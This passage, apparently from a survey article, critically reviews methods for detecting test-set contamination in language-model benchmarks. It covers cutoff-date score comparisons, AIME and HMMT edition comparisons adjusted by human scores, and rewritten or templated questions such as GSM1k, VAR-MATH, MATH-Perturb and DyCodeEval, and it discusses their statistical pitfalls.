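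The evidence of leakage is strongest for GPT-4o. Its estimated drop is similar with either control alone, at 9.4 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 8.6 with DeepSeek-R1. The estimate also stays between 8.4 and 10.0 points when the period on each side of the cutoff varies from 100 to 300 days, although it is statistically significant only for periods of 160 days or more. No date more than a month from GPT-4o's cutoff gives a larger drop. The dispute over R1's cutoff doesn't weaken this result much. If R1's cutoff was also October 2023, leakage may have caused a drop in R1's scores too, and subtracting that drop would make GPT-4o's estimate too small.

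For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the interval just includes zero once the comparison takes difficulty into account. DeepSeek-V3's estimate at its own cutoff could be due to chance, but the model had significant drops of 7.9 and 10.3 points at April and May 2024, two or three months earlier. Zhang and Stadie think its training data may have included many solutions to contests from that spring and may not have ended sharply at the official cutoff. An inexact cutoff date would produce much the same pattern.

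GPT-5's result casts doubt on the whole method. Leakage would raise GPT-5's estimate, but the estimate is almost 12 points below zero, and its interval excludes zero. GPT-5 and its controls must have changed differently for some other reason, which violates the assumption behind the calculation. If such a mismatch can produce −12 points for one model, a smaller one could produce +9 for another. Zhang and Stadie found no significant jumps in the controls themselves. At GPT-4o's cutoff, however, the interval for the controls' jump ran from −9.3 to 7.7 points, so a jump almost as large as GPT-4o's estimate can't be ruled out.

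### When a language model rewrites the questions

Another way to find the cause of a drop is to reword the problems and see whether the drop remains. In *Test of Time*, Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini rewrite the 400 problems in the first release of LiveCodeBench, which date from May 2023 to March 2024. The new versions have different names, settings and test values, but the same algorithm solves them. In one example, finding two numbers in an array that add up to a target becomes finding two weights with a given total. GPT-4 and GPT-4o both did worse on the newer original problems than on the older ones, but showed no clear drop on the rewritten versions.

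Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that a drop after the cutoff is an unreliable sign of contamination. For GPT-4o, though, it arguably supports the suspicion of contamination. If the newer problems had simply been harder, rewriting the problems without changing the algorithm should have preserved the drop. If GPT-4o had relied on memorized solutions tied to the original wording, rewriting would lower its score on the old problems only.

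That explanation works less well for GPT-4. The training cutoff of its June 2023 version predates all 400 problems, so if Zhang and colleagues tested that version, leaked problems can't have caused its original drop. In that case, the rewriting must have removed the drop in another way, perhaps by changing the difficulty of some problems. Knowing whether scores fell on the old problems or rose on the new ones would help, but Zhang and colleagues present the result only as a graph, without scores or intervals.

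Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast with questions based on research papers. They first used o4-mini to write 1,643 questions from theorems in mathematics and physics papers published between May 2023 and June 2025. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after their cutoffs (interval 0.6 to 3.8). They then asked models to fill in phrases removed from the abstracts of such papers. On one set of papers, scores fell after the cutoff by 3.8 points for GPT-4o-mini, 5.3 for Llama-3.1-405B and 3.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On another set, the scores of three newer models fell by only 0.7 to 2.3 points.

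To see what the models might be drawing on, the researchers examined 40 papers that were certainly in the training data of Olmo 2, an earlier model in the open Olmo series. For each question, they ranked 10,000 documents using influence functions, which estimate how much each training document affects a particular answer. On fill-in-the-blank questions, the source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the questions and in the top three for all of them. On questions that o4-mini wrote from the same papers, the source paper ranked first for 17.5% and in the top three for 25%. With only 40 papers, these percentages are imprecise, but the difference is large.

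These results show that when a language model writes a live benchmark's questions, scores can stay steady across the cutoff even if the source documents were in the training data. Steady scores therefore don't prove that the questions are clean. One explanation is that training on a paper may do little to help a model answer a new, multi-step question about it, in which case the exposure hardly inflates the score. The other is that leakage does raise scores on the older questions, but the newer questions are easier, which hides the effect. Zhang and colleagues suggest that recent papers may include more trivial results, which would make the newer questions easier.

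Rewriting questions doesn't always remove the drop in scores after the cutoff. Zhang and colleagues also had o4-mini reword multiple-choice questions about dated events from Wikipedia. With the reworded questions, GPT-4o-mini's drop shrank from 7.6 points to 5.0, and GPT-4 went from a 1.0-point drop to a 2.8-point gain. A model trained on text about an event can often recognize the event in any wording, but recalling the code for a contest problem may depend more on recognizing the problem statement.

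### Benchmarks with steady scores across dates

Date checks on two newer programming benchmarks found little sign of contamination. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) built *InteractBench* from 322 problems in which a program has to discover hidden information by asking a limited number of questions. They tested for leakage with six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. For each year, they averaged a model's score over all problems from that year onward. The averages changed gradually, with no sudden drop.

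This way of averaging can hide a sudden drop in scores, because every average except the last combines several years. Suppose a benchmark has the same number of problems from each year, and a model solves 50% of those from each of 2021, 2022 and 2023, but only 30% of those from 2024 and 2025.

| First year included | Score for that year alone | Average from that year onward |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 50% | 42% |
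| 2022 | 50% | 40% |
| 2023 | 50% | 37% |
| 2024 | 30% | 30% |
| 2025 | 30% | 30% |

The yearly scores fall by 20 points between 2023 and 2024. The averages fall by 2, then 3, then 7 points, which looks like a gradual decline. Grouping problems by whole year is also coarse when a model's cutoff falls partway through a year. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both came out near the end of 2025, so most of the problems are probably older than their cutoffs. If a model had trained on solutions from every year, its scores could be steady because all of them were inflated.

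A test that is too small can also produce a steady profile. Zhang and Stadie define the smallest reliably detectable effect as 2.8 standard errors, which a test would detect 80% of the time. For their comparison of GPT-4o on about 400 problems, that is roughly 11 points. The comparison would usually miss a leak that raised scores by 5 points, even though that is enough to change the order of models on a leaderboard.

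*LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tests 34 models on 403 problems from 72 informatics contests held between 2023 and 2025. In addition to comparing scores by release date, it checks how familiar the tasks were to the models and how similar the models' code was to existing code. It reports minimal evidence of contamination. The code comparison could catch a copied solution even if leakage had raised scores equally at all dates, but it is less likely to catch a model that remembers the key idea of a solution and writes its own code.

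## Comparing old and new editions of the same contest

A model may score lower on questions published after its training cutoff simply because they are harder. Contests for people partly solve this problem, because students' scores show how hard each edition was. MathArena uses student scores to compare models on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME and HMMT, and reports "strong signs of contamination in AIME 2024".

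### Adjusting for difficulty with human scores

The plot shows each model as a point, with its 2025 score on the horizontal axis and its 2024 score on the vertical axis. If the two exams were equally hard and neither had leaked, the points would lie near the diagonal. To allow for a harder or easier year, the plot also includes a line based on the quantiles of human scores. Each point on this line pairs the 2025 and 2024 scores at the same quantile, such as the scores that 90% of contestants fell below in each year.

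Suppose a contestant needed 60% to reach the top tenth in 2025 but only 50% in 2024. That would mean the 2024 exam was harder, and the line predicts that a model scoring 60% in 2025 would score 50% in 2024. If the model scored 65% in 2024, it would be 15 points above the line, although its two scores differ by only 5 points.

Most models were 10 to 20 points above the line on AIME, but the gap was much smaller on HMMT. Balunovic and colleagues think this is because HMMT is less well known and therefore less likely to be in training data.

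The most extreme case was QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, which beat its expected AIME 2024 score by "nearly 60%". It solved 33.3% of AIME 2025. If students found the two exams about equally hard, its 2024 score would be above 90% if the figure means percentage points, or about 53% if it means a relative increase. The reported gap would be much less unusual in the second case, at about 20 points.

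Memorization tests support the suspicion about Qwen models. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports how often models could complete a question word for word when given its first 60%. Qwen2.5-32B, which is the same size as QwQ, did so for 40% of the AIME 2024 questions and none of the AIME 2025 questions. A Llama model completed none from either year. This shows that Qwen2.5-32B had seen many of the 2024 questions, but it doesn't show how many points that added to its score or to QwQ's.

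### High scores on the new exams

The same team found that strong models did well on contests they couldn't have seen. OpenAI released o3-mini a few days before the 2025 AIME. At its highest effort setting, the model scored 86.7% on that exam and 67.5% on HMMT 2025, slightly above the 84.4% and 66.8% for the top 1% of human contestants. Balunovic and colleagues say they were the first to show, in February 2025, that reasoning models' performance on older contests "generalizes well to newer ones".

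*ai did well on the 2025 aime* (2025), a blog post written the week after AIME I, found that the top models' scores were in line with those on the 2024 contest and took this as some reassurance about contamination. The comparison used only the 15 questions of AIME I.

The two findings are compatible, since a model can be good at new problems and still gain a few points from old ones it has seen. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), on two small reasoning models from Microsoft, gives unadjusted AIME scores for 12 models, including these eight:

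| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.0 | 86.7 | 5.3 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 88.0 | 82.5 | 5.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.5 | 65.8 | 13.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7 | 70.4 | 8.3 |
| o1 | 74.6 | 71.4 | 3.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 74.6 | 63.1 | 11.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 69.3 | 51.5 | 17.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.3 | 53.0 | 2.3 |

Even the finished QwQ-32B scored only 79.5% on AIME 2024, so a score above 90% for its preview version is hard to believe.

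The 12 models' scores drop by about 7 points on average, less than the 10 to 20 points by which most of MathArena's models exceeded the human line. The two sets of models overlap but aren't identical. If they are comparable, the human adjustment must widen the gap, which would mean that students found the 2025 exam easier than the 2024 one. Much of the result would then depend on assuming that an exam that is easier for students is also easier for models.

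### Other explanations for the gap

Two editions that are equally hard for students may not be equally hard for models, because people and models find different questions hard. A long calculation takes up much of a student's three hours but is routine for a reasoning model. Models have more trouble with geometry that depends on a diagram, which they mostly solve by brute force with coordinates.

The effect of a different mix of topics can be estimated. Across MathArena's 2025 contests, models averaged 64.5% on algebra and 48.8% on combinatorics, the mathematics of counting. Replacing three combinatorics questions with algebra questions in one year's AIME would raise the average model's score by only about 1.6 points. Topics alone are therefore unlikely to explain a gap of 10 to 20 points, but questions within a topic can also differ in how well they suit models or students.

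On a 30-question exam, a gap of 10 to 20 points is three to six questions. If a model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, as Miller assumes, and it attempts each question four times, the margin of error on the difference between two such exams is about 18 points. The human line removes any of this noise that students and models share, so the real margin is probably smaller. Even so, for a single model, most gaps in this range could be due to chance in the choice of questions.

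Having many models above the line doesn't solve this problem, because they all answered the same questions. If AIME 2024 happened to include four questions that suit language models, nearly every mid-strength model would be above the line. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) sorts the AIME 2025 questions by the average accuracy of six models and finds a similar pattern across them, in which models that solve the harder questions generally also solve the easier ones. Five of the six come from the Qwen family or build on it, which probably makes them more alike than a broader sample would be. But many of MathArena's open models also share a base model, so their strengths and leaked questions aren't independent either.

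The gap between old and new editions is smaller on HMMT than on AIME. This favors contamination as the explanation, since leaks should matter less for a less famous contest. But HMMT adds only one more pair of small exams, and the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance.

AIME scores vary from year to year. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* breaks down scores by year from 1983 to 2025 and finds that most models did substantially worse on two exams, 1994 and 2025. The 1994 questions had been public for three decades, so novelty can't explain the low scores that year, though the 1994 result is especially noisy because there was only one AIME, with 15 questions. A low score in 2025 could likewise come from the questions themselves.

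The long run of old exams also provides a larger sample. Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, tested nine models on 933 AIME questions from 1983 to 2024 and on the 30 from 2025. Every model did worse on the 2025 questions. The larger sample makes the old scores more precise, but the new scores still rest on 30 questions. Including exams from so many years also makes it harder to rule out a difference in difficulty as the cause of the drop, because the early exams may have been easier and the comparison doesn't adjust for how human contestants scored.

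*Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) examines one such drop more closely. A reasoning model with a July 2024 cutoff scored 58.5% on the 1983–2024 questions and 36.7% on AIME 2025. The paper separates attempts in which the model finished its reasoning from those in which it didn't:

| | AIME 1983–2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions on which the model finished | 62.0% | 36.7% |
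| Accuracy when it finished | 90.3% | 100% |
| Accuracy when it did not finish | 6.6% | 0% |

The paper concludes that the newer questions were harder, because the model correctly answered every one it finished. That doesn't rule out memorization, since a model that remembers a solution may also finish sooner. The paper suggests that the 6.6% reflects partly memorized answers, but the 0% for 2025 is weak support. If the model had the same 6.6% chance of being right on each of the 19 unfinished questions, it would get none right about 27% of the time.

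### Margins of error that count repeated answers

MathArena calculates its published margins as if repeated answers to the same question were independent, as it did for GPT-5's average. This makes the margins too narrow for comparisons between years. For example, if a model scored 55% on the 20 Project Euler problems with four attempts at each, MathArena's formula would treat the 80 answers as independent and give a margin of 10.9 points. Treating each problem as a single observation would give a margin of 21.8 points.

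Miller warns against pooling repeated answers in this way. The smaller margin would be right only if the model's four answers to a problem were unrelated, and the larger one only if the model always got all four right or all four wrong. If the model's chances of solving the problems were evenly spread, as in Miller's example, the margin would be about 15 points. It would be wider for a model that reliably solves some problems and reliably fails the rest.

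To test their method of averaging four attempts per problem, Balunovic and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per problem from each of four models and calculated 25 scores for each model, each based on four solutions per problem. The scores were close together, which they take as support for the method. This shows that a model would score similarly if it took the same exam again, but not how much its score would change on a different exam, which is the uncertainty that matters when comparing 2024 with 2025.

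MathArena's rank intervals have a similar weakness. To compare two models, a program repeatedly swaps their answers at random and checks how often the score difference is at least as large as the real one. Comparing models on the same problems is sound, but the program swaps each answer separately instead of swapping all four answers to a problem together. This treats repeated attempts at a problem as independent, so the intervals are probably too narrow.

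### Older versions of new questions

A new contest can still contain familiar questions. Balunovic and colleagues used Deep Research, OpenAI's web-search agent, and found that eight problems from AIME 2025 and one from HMMT 2025 resemble older problems online.

The closest match is the first AIME question, about the bases in which 17 divides 97. A Quora question asks in which bases b + 7 divides 9b + 7. This is the same problem with the first step already done, and a model that had learned its solution would only need to add the two bases. Other matches are looser. One AIME question has the same setup as a tutoring site's problem about a circle inside an isosceles trapezoid, and another resembles a forum question about arranging the numbers 1 to 9 in a grid.

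Balunovic and colleagues think these matches don't affect the overall results because most of the matched questions are easy. The positions of these questions support this, since AIME questions generally get harder as the exam goes on and none of the eight is among the last five in either exam. They are numbers 1, 3, 5, 6 and 10 of AIME I and numbers 2, 7 and 10 of AIME II.

The possible effect is larger for weaker models. A model that would solve 90% of the eight questions anyway would gain less than 3 points on its AIME score by remembering all the answers. A model that would solve only half of them could gain 13 points. Similar older problems probably exist for AIME 2024 too. If they help equally in both years, the difference between the two scores doesn't change.

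AIME 2025 has also been public since February 2025, so newer models may have trained on the exact questions. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) tested for this with 90 models. It used each model's MATH-500 score to predict its AIME 2025 score, then checked whether models released after the exam did better than predicted. They did slightly better, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. Even a larger difference would have been ambiguous, since newer models may have had more training on other hard contest problems.

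MathArena now routinely compares editions of its newer tests, which use questions from recent research papers. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, a model's scores on editions from before and after its release are "almost always very consistent".

### How test settings change claimed gains

Many papers in early 2025 reported that new training methods had raised small models' AIME 2024 scores by several points. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested these models under the same conditions, because differences between the original tests could have produced gains of that size. Some papers averaged scores over 64 attempts per question, while others used a single attempt. The limit on a model's output ranged from about 3,000 tokens to 32,768, and a low limit can cut off a model before it answers.

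Temperature and top-p control how randomly a model chooses its words. A higher temperature makes unlikely words more common, while top-p limits the choice to the most likely words whose probabilities add up to a given share. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p moved them by up to 8. Leaving out the model's chat format also lowered scores. A paper that tunes these settings for its own model but not for the model it started from can report a gain that does not come from training.

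The software used for testing seemed to matter less. One model scored 22.2% on AIME 2024 with one testing program and 17.7% with another, while a second model scored 26.6% with both. The gap between the first model's scores may be due to chance, since each score was the average of only three runs.

Larger models' scores also vary between runs. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* describes 50 runs of each model on AIME 2025, in which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B scored from 30% to 70% and o3-mini from 70% to 100%. Different testers can also get different averages. MathArena measured o1 at 81.7% on AIME 2025, while the Phi-4 report gives 71.4%, perhaps because the two evaluations used different effort settings. That difference is as large as many gaps that researchers attribute to contamination.

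When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the models, many of the gains disappeared. The Open-RS models, for example, were reported to improve by 10 to 15 points on several tests, but in the retest they showed no significant improvement over the model they started from. Of the methods that applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's smallest distilled model, only DeepScaleR produced a clear gain across tests.

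### Gains on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025

The retest also covered AIME 2025, which shows whether the remaining gains carried over to a newer exam. The table gives each model's improvement in percentage points over the model it started from, based on averages of ten runs. The last three models were trained on worked solutions instead of with reinforcement learning.

| Model | Starting model | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
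|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-1.5B | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| FastCuRL | R1-Distill-1.5B | 7.6 | 4.7 |
| STILL-3 | R1-Distill-1.5B | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10.0 | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 16.4 | 15.7 |
| s1.1 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.7 | 13.7 |
| OpenThinker | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 18.2 | 18.7 |
| OpenThinker2 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.7 | 33.7 |

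Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement-learning methods are very prone to overfitting and that training on worked solutions generalizes better, partly because the reinforcement-learning models scored much lower on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024. But R1-Distill-7B, before any reinforcement learning, fell by 13.3 points, and OpenThinker2 fell by 12.0. A model's gain over its starting model is a better guide than its drop between exams, because a harder exam or a leak of exam problems into the pretraining data affects the starting model as well.

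The evidence of overfitting is clearest for LIMR and Oat-Zero, whose gains of 10.0 and 7.3 points almost vanished on the newer edition. Run-to-run noise can't explain this, because it gives each gain a margin of error of only about 3 points. Both models started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which can reproduce some AIME 2024 questions from memory, and reinforcement learning may have made it better at recalling their answers.

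Another possibility is that AIME 2025 was too hard to reveal these models' progress. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved only 8.7% of it before the extra training, compared with 20.7% of AIME 2024. LIMR's training raised the 2024 score by about half. The same proportional gain on AIME 2025 would have been about 4 points, but the score fell by about 1, so difficulty doesn't explain LIMR's result well. For Oat-Zero, a proportional gain would have been about 3 points, which is small enough that noise could hide it.

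The case against FastCuRL is much weaker. Its gains on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 differ by 2.9 points, but the margin of error on that difference is nearly 6 points from run-to-run noise alone. Hochlehnert and colleagues say its AIME 2024 gain doesn't carry over significantly to AIME 2025, but this doesn't show that the two gains differ.

DeepScaleR and Open Reasoner Zero kept nearly all of their gains, so reinforcement learning doesn't always overfit to the older exam. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus is another counterexample. Its developers trained Phi-4-reasoning for 90 steps of RLVR on mathematics and kept the version with the best AIME 2024 score. Its score rose by 6.7 points on AIME 2024 and by 14.9 on AIME 2025, even though choosing a model by its AIME 2024 score is a form of contamination and should favor that exam. AIME 2025 came out after the developers had finalized the training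 data for Phi-4-reasoning.

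## Rewriting test questions and generating new ones

Researchers who don't want to wait for new contests can make new questions from an old test. They can write questions of the same kind, change the numbers in existing ones, or change a question so that it needs a different solution. As with old and new contests, a lower score on the new version is evidence of memorization only if the two versions are equally hard.

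### New questions that match an old test

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write GSM1k, a test of 1,205 new questions in the style of GSM8K's grade-school word problems. A second person solved each question without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the questions on which the two answers differed, a third of the total. They then removed more questions until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K.

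People asked to pick the one GSM1k question out of a set of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 questions from GSM1k and 4.1 from GSM8K, so GSM1k was probably no harder.

Some small open models, especially in the Phi and Mistral families, scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k. The scores of the leading models of 2024 dropped little or not at all. Phi-2's score dropped by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new questions, so it had learned some arithmetic as well as memorized some answers. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral cleaned the training data for that model alone. They think a strong enough model learns the skill so well that having seen the questions makes little difference.

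This method is expensive, and the new questions must stay private or they will leak too. Testing a commercial model also means sending the questions to its developer's servers.

### Changing the numbers in a question

Turning an existing question into a template takes less work. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) did this with 100 GSM8K questions in *GSM-Symbolic* and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested scored lower on the new versions, and changing numbers lowered scores more than changing names. They suggested contamination as one explanation. They also hypothesized that language models can't reason logically and only imitate the steps in their training data.

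Later analyses weakened both conclusions. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025) found that only 3 of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. The new versions could also contain larger numbers. In one GSM8K question, a child has 62 toys, 14 of which are bouncy balls. The template picks a total between 100 and 500 and between 85 and 200 bouncy balls, so it can't produce the original question. Using a separate test of addition, the post estimates that arithmetic errors caused by these larger numbers would alone lower one small model's accuracy on this template by 4.5 points, compared with the model's overall drop of 5.9 points.

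Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models and found statistically significant drops in eight. The new versions of the questions contained larger numbers overall, and accounting for this left only four of the drops significant. For two of the eight models, they found no better explanation than reliance on learned patterns.

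Mirzadeh and colleagues reported much larger drops when they added a clause meant to be irrelevant, such as a remark that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a blog post, repeats the experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original questions were never released, so the post uses new clauses written by Opus. The drop reappeared at first, but it shrank to between 0 and 2 points on the 117 of 945 questions whose added clause another model judged truly irrelevant. That sample is large enough to reveal a 30-point drop, though it could miss a drop of a few points.

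### VAR-MATH

*VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, July 2025) applied the template method to AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. One AMC question asks for the area of the region where ||x| − 1| + ||y| − 1| ≤ 1. The template replaces each 1 with *a*. The region then consists of four squares with an area of 2*a*² each, so the answer is 8*a*², which is 8 for the original question and 72 when *a* is 3.

Yao and colleagues worked out the general answers by hand and chose the values that each variable may take. Sometimes several numbers have to change together. For example, an AIME 2025 question gives the distances between points on a line and asks for the area of a triangle. The template adds the same amount to three of the distances, which keeps the figure consistent.

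Templates could be made from 37 of the 40 AMC questions, 24 of the 30 AIME 2024 questions, and 25 of the 30 AIME 2025 questions. The modified AIME tests have 126 and 130 questions, which fits five versions of each template plus one unchanged copy of every other question. If so, up to a fifth of the original questions in each AIME test remain unchanged, which would hide some of the effect of memorization.

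Models answer each version repeatedly, and Yao and colleagues calculate two scores. The "loose" score is the average accuracy over all versions. The "strict" score gives credit for a question only if the model solves every version. The main result uses the strict score. The performance of six 7-billion-parameter models, five of them trained with reinforcement learning, fell by an average of 47.9% on AMC 2023, 58.8% on AIME 2024 and 72.9% on AIME 2025. Yao and colleagues conclude that some reinforcement-learning methods teach shortcuts that fail when the numbers change.

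### Why the strict score exaggerates memorization

These percentages compare one correct answer on the old test with up to five on the new one. Suppose a model has never seen a question and solves each version 80% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of solving all five is

0.8^5 = 0.33

so its score falls from 80% to 33% without any contamination. The relative drop is larger on harder questions. A model that solves each version 40% of the time solves all five only 1% of the time, while one that solves each version 95% of the time still gets all five 77% of the time. This could explain why the drop was largest on AIME 2025, the newest and hardest of the three tests for these models, although contamination should have affected it least. It also helps explain why the strongest models lost the least.

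Comparing the original score with the average over the new versions removes this effect, because both measure the chance of getting a single question right. The table gives the original, average and strict scores for six of the models, in percent.

| Model | AIME 2024: original | Average | All versions right | AIME 2025: original | Average | All versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10.8 | 7.9 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
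| Oat-Zero-7B | 34.0 | 22.3 | 12.8 | 9.2 | 8.4 | 1.2 |
| Light-R1-7B-DS | 40.8 | 40.6 | 23.8 | 32.7 | 30.3 | 17.1 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 51.7 | 50.9 | 29.8 | 37.3 | 32.2 | 21.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 86.8 | 82.3 | 73.7 | 81.5 | 75.2 | 61.3 |
| o4-mini-high | 91.8 | 89.0 | 78.1 | 93.4 | 87.0 | 76.7 |

Light-R1 did as well on the changed AIME 2024 questions as on the originals, but its strict score was 42% below its original score. The average score for the six 7-billion-parameter models fell only about 15% on AMC 2023, 16% on AIME 2024 and 14% on AIME 2025.

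Another fair comparison would also require five correct answers in a row on the original question. That would show whether a model is more reliable on the published numbers than on new ones.

*UGMathBench* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also requires a model to solve every version of a problem. It has 5,062 undergraduate problems from a university's online homework system, each in three versions with different numbers. The best model, OpenAI's o1-mini, solved all three versions of 56.3% of the problems, and the paper's other figures imply an average accuracy of about 68%. If every problem had been equally hard for o1-mini, that accuracy would have led it to solve all three versions of only 31% of them, so it was fairly consistent.

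Xu and colleagues treat a gap of zero between the two scores as true reasoning. That is a demanding standard, since on a sample of 100 problems, students got only 56.5% right on their first attempt and 96.1% by their last. The gap alone also can't be used to identify contamination, because there is no separate score for a version the model is likely to have seen.

### What the average scores show

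The remaining drops in VAR-MATH show some signs of memorization. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which could complete many AMC questions from a fragment, fell from 36.9% to 22.7% on AMC 2023. Oat-Zero, which was trained from it, lost almost 12 points on AIME 2024 but less than 1 on AIME 2025. When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested Oat-Zero, its gain from reinforcement learning also nearly vanished on AIME 2025, so both methods suggest that AIME 2024 was memorized.

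The results give less support to the claim about reinforcement learning in general. On AMC 2023, Oat-Zero led Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 29 points on the original questions and by 32 points on the versions with changed numbers. On AIME 2024, its lead shrank from 23 points to 14. Oat-Zero therefore kept most of its improvement when the numbers changed, which could be due to either better reasoning or practice at contest mathematics.

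*VeRA* (2026) describes a useful control for this kind of test: changing two years of the same exam by similar amounts. Scores fell twice as much on AIME 2024 as on AIME 2025, as we would expect from contamination. But *VeRA* notes that the size of a change doesn't show how much harder the question becomes, and each year's exam again has only 30 original questions.

### Versions that are harder, ambiguous or unchanged

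Changing a number can make a question unclear. In an AIME 2024 problem about a lottery, Jen picks four numbers from the set {1, 2, 3, …, 9, 10}. VAR-MATH's template replaces only the 10, so one version can read {1, 2, 3, …, 9, 20}. The stored answer, 786, is correct only if the set has 20 numbers. A careful reader could read it as a set of ten numbers, 1 through 9 and 20, and answer 116, which the grader would mark wrong.

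Other templates don't change the answer. One AMC question asks for the angle between two lines, and its template only generates slopes that make the answer 45 degrees, so a model that has memorized "45" gets every version right.

In VAR-MATH, the four strongest models lost an average of 4.0 points on the rewritten AIME 2024 questions and 6.5 on the rewritten AIME 2025 questions. Memorization could explain these losses, since all four models were released after both exams, but so could rewrites that are flawed or harder than the originals. A few such rewrites that every model fails would produce similar losses across models, and the losses on AIME 2025 were nearly identical, between 6.3 and 6.9 points.

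### Changes that require a different solution

Even a perfect template can't reveal that a model has memorized the method and only puts in the new numbers. To try to detect this, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, had doctoral students write two variants of each of 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH dataset. The "simple" variant has a new answer but needs the same method. The "hard" variant looks almost the same as the original, but the original method no longer works.

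In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three of them are chosen at random to give a presentation. The chance that they sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. The hard variant also puts the presenters in order and requires the second to sit next to both the first and the third. The second presenter must now sit in the middle of the three, which has a 1/3 chance, so the answer is 1/36. In 20 attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right ten times, and about three times it ignored the order and answered 1/12.

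| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The two top-scoring reasoning models did about as well on the simple variants as on the originals, which is evidence that they had not memorized the answers. Their scores fell by 14 to 16 points on the hard variants, but those problems also require more advanced mathematics, so even a model with no memory of the originals would do worse on them. To estimate how much memorization contributed, Huang and colleagues read 20 of each model's errors on hard variants. They attributed eight of o1-mini's errors (40%) and five of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to memorization.

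MetaMath-13B is a case of severe memorization. Some of the 279 problems come from MATH's public training set and the rest from its test set. The model solved 32% of the original training problems but only 7% of their simple variants. On the test problems, it solved 5% of the originals and 8% of the variants. Since accuracy did not drop on the test problems, the variants are unlikely to have been simply harder, which suggests that changing the numbers can clearly expose memorized answers.

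### Rewriting programming problems

For code, changing the numbers in a problem does little, since a program has to handle many inputs anyway. Chen, Pusarla and Ray (2025), in *DyCodeEval*, change the story around a problem and keep the algorithm, as o4-mini did when it rewrote LiveCodeBench problems. They start from HumanEval and MBPP, the set of beginner's Python exercises. Claude 3.5 Sonnet does the work in four steps:

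1. It proposes settings such as banking or health care.
2. It gives each input of the program a meaning in the chosen setting.
3. It rewrites the problem to fit.
4. It checks that the new problem still matches the original and its solution, and starts again if it doesn't.

In one example, a plain exercise in splitting a string into words becomes a task for a developer who has to find keywords in social media posts. The original tests still work because the required program is the same.

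To test the method, Chen and colleagues deliberately trained small Llama models on the benchmark. They compared ordinary pass@3 with a version in which each of the three attempts uses a different rewrite of the question. Both measures require only one successful attempt, so they avoid the problem with VAR-MATH's strict score.

| Model | Original problems, pass@3 | Rewritten problems, pass@3 |
|---|---|---|
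| Llama-3.2-1B | 22% | 17% |
| The same model after training on the test | 82% | 13% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 31% |
| The same model after training on the test | 88% | 24% |

The leaked problems raised scores on the original problems by more than 50 points but slightly lowered scores on the rewrites. The models apparently learned to connect each solution with the exact wording of its problem. A stronger model, or one that had also seen paraphrases, might recognize the algorithm even when the problem's story changed.

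The Llama models also did 4 or 5 points worse on the rewrites before this training, and CodeLlama-13B did 11 points worse. Either those models had seen the original problems in pretraining or the rewrites are harder to follow. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some rewrites contain too much information and could confuse a reader. When they checked a sample by hand, 95% of the problems rewritten by Claude 3.5 Sonnet were consistent with the originals, compared with 83% for the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku.

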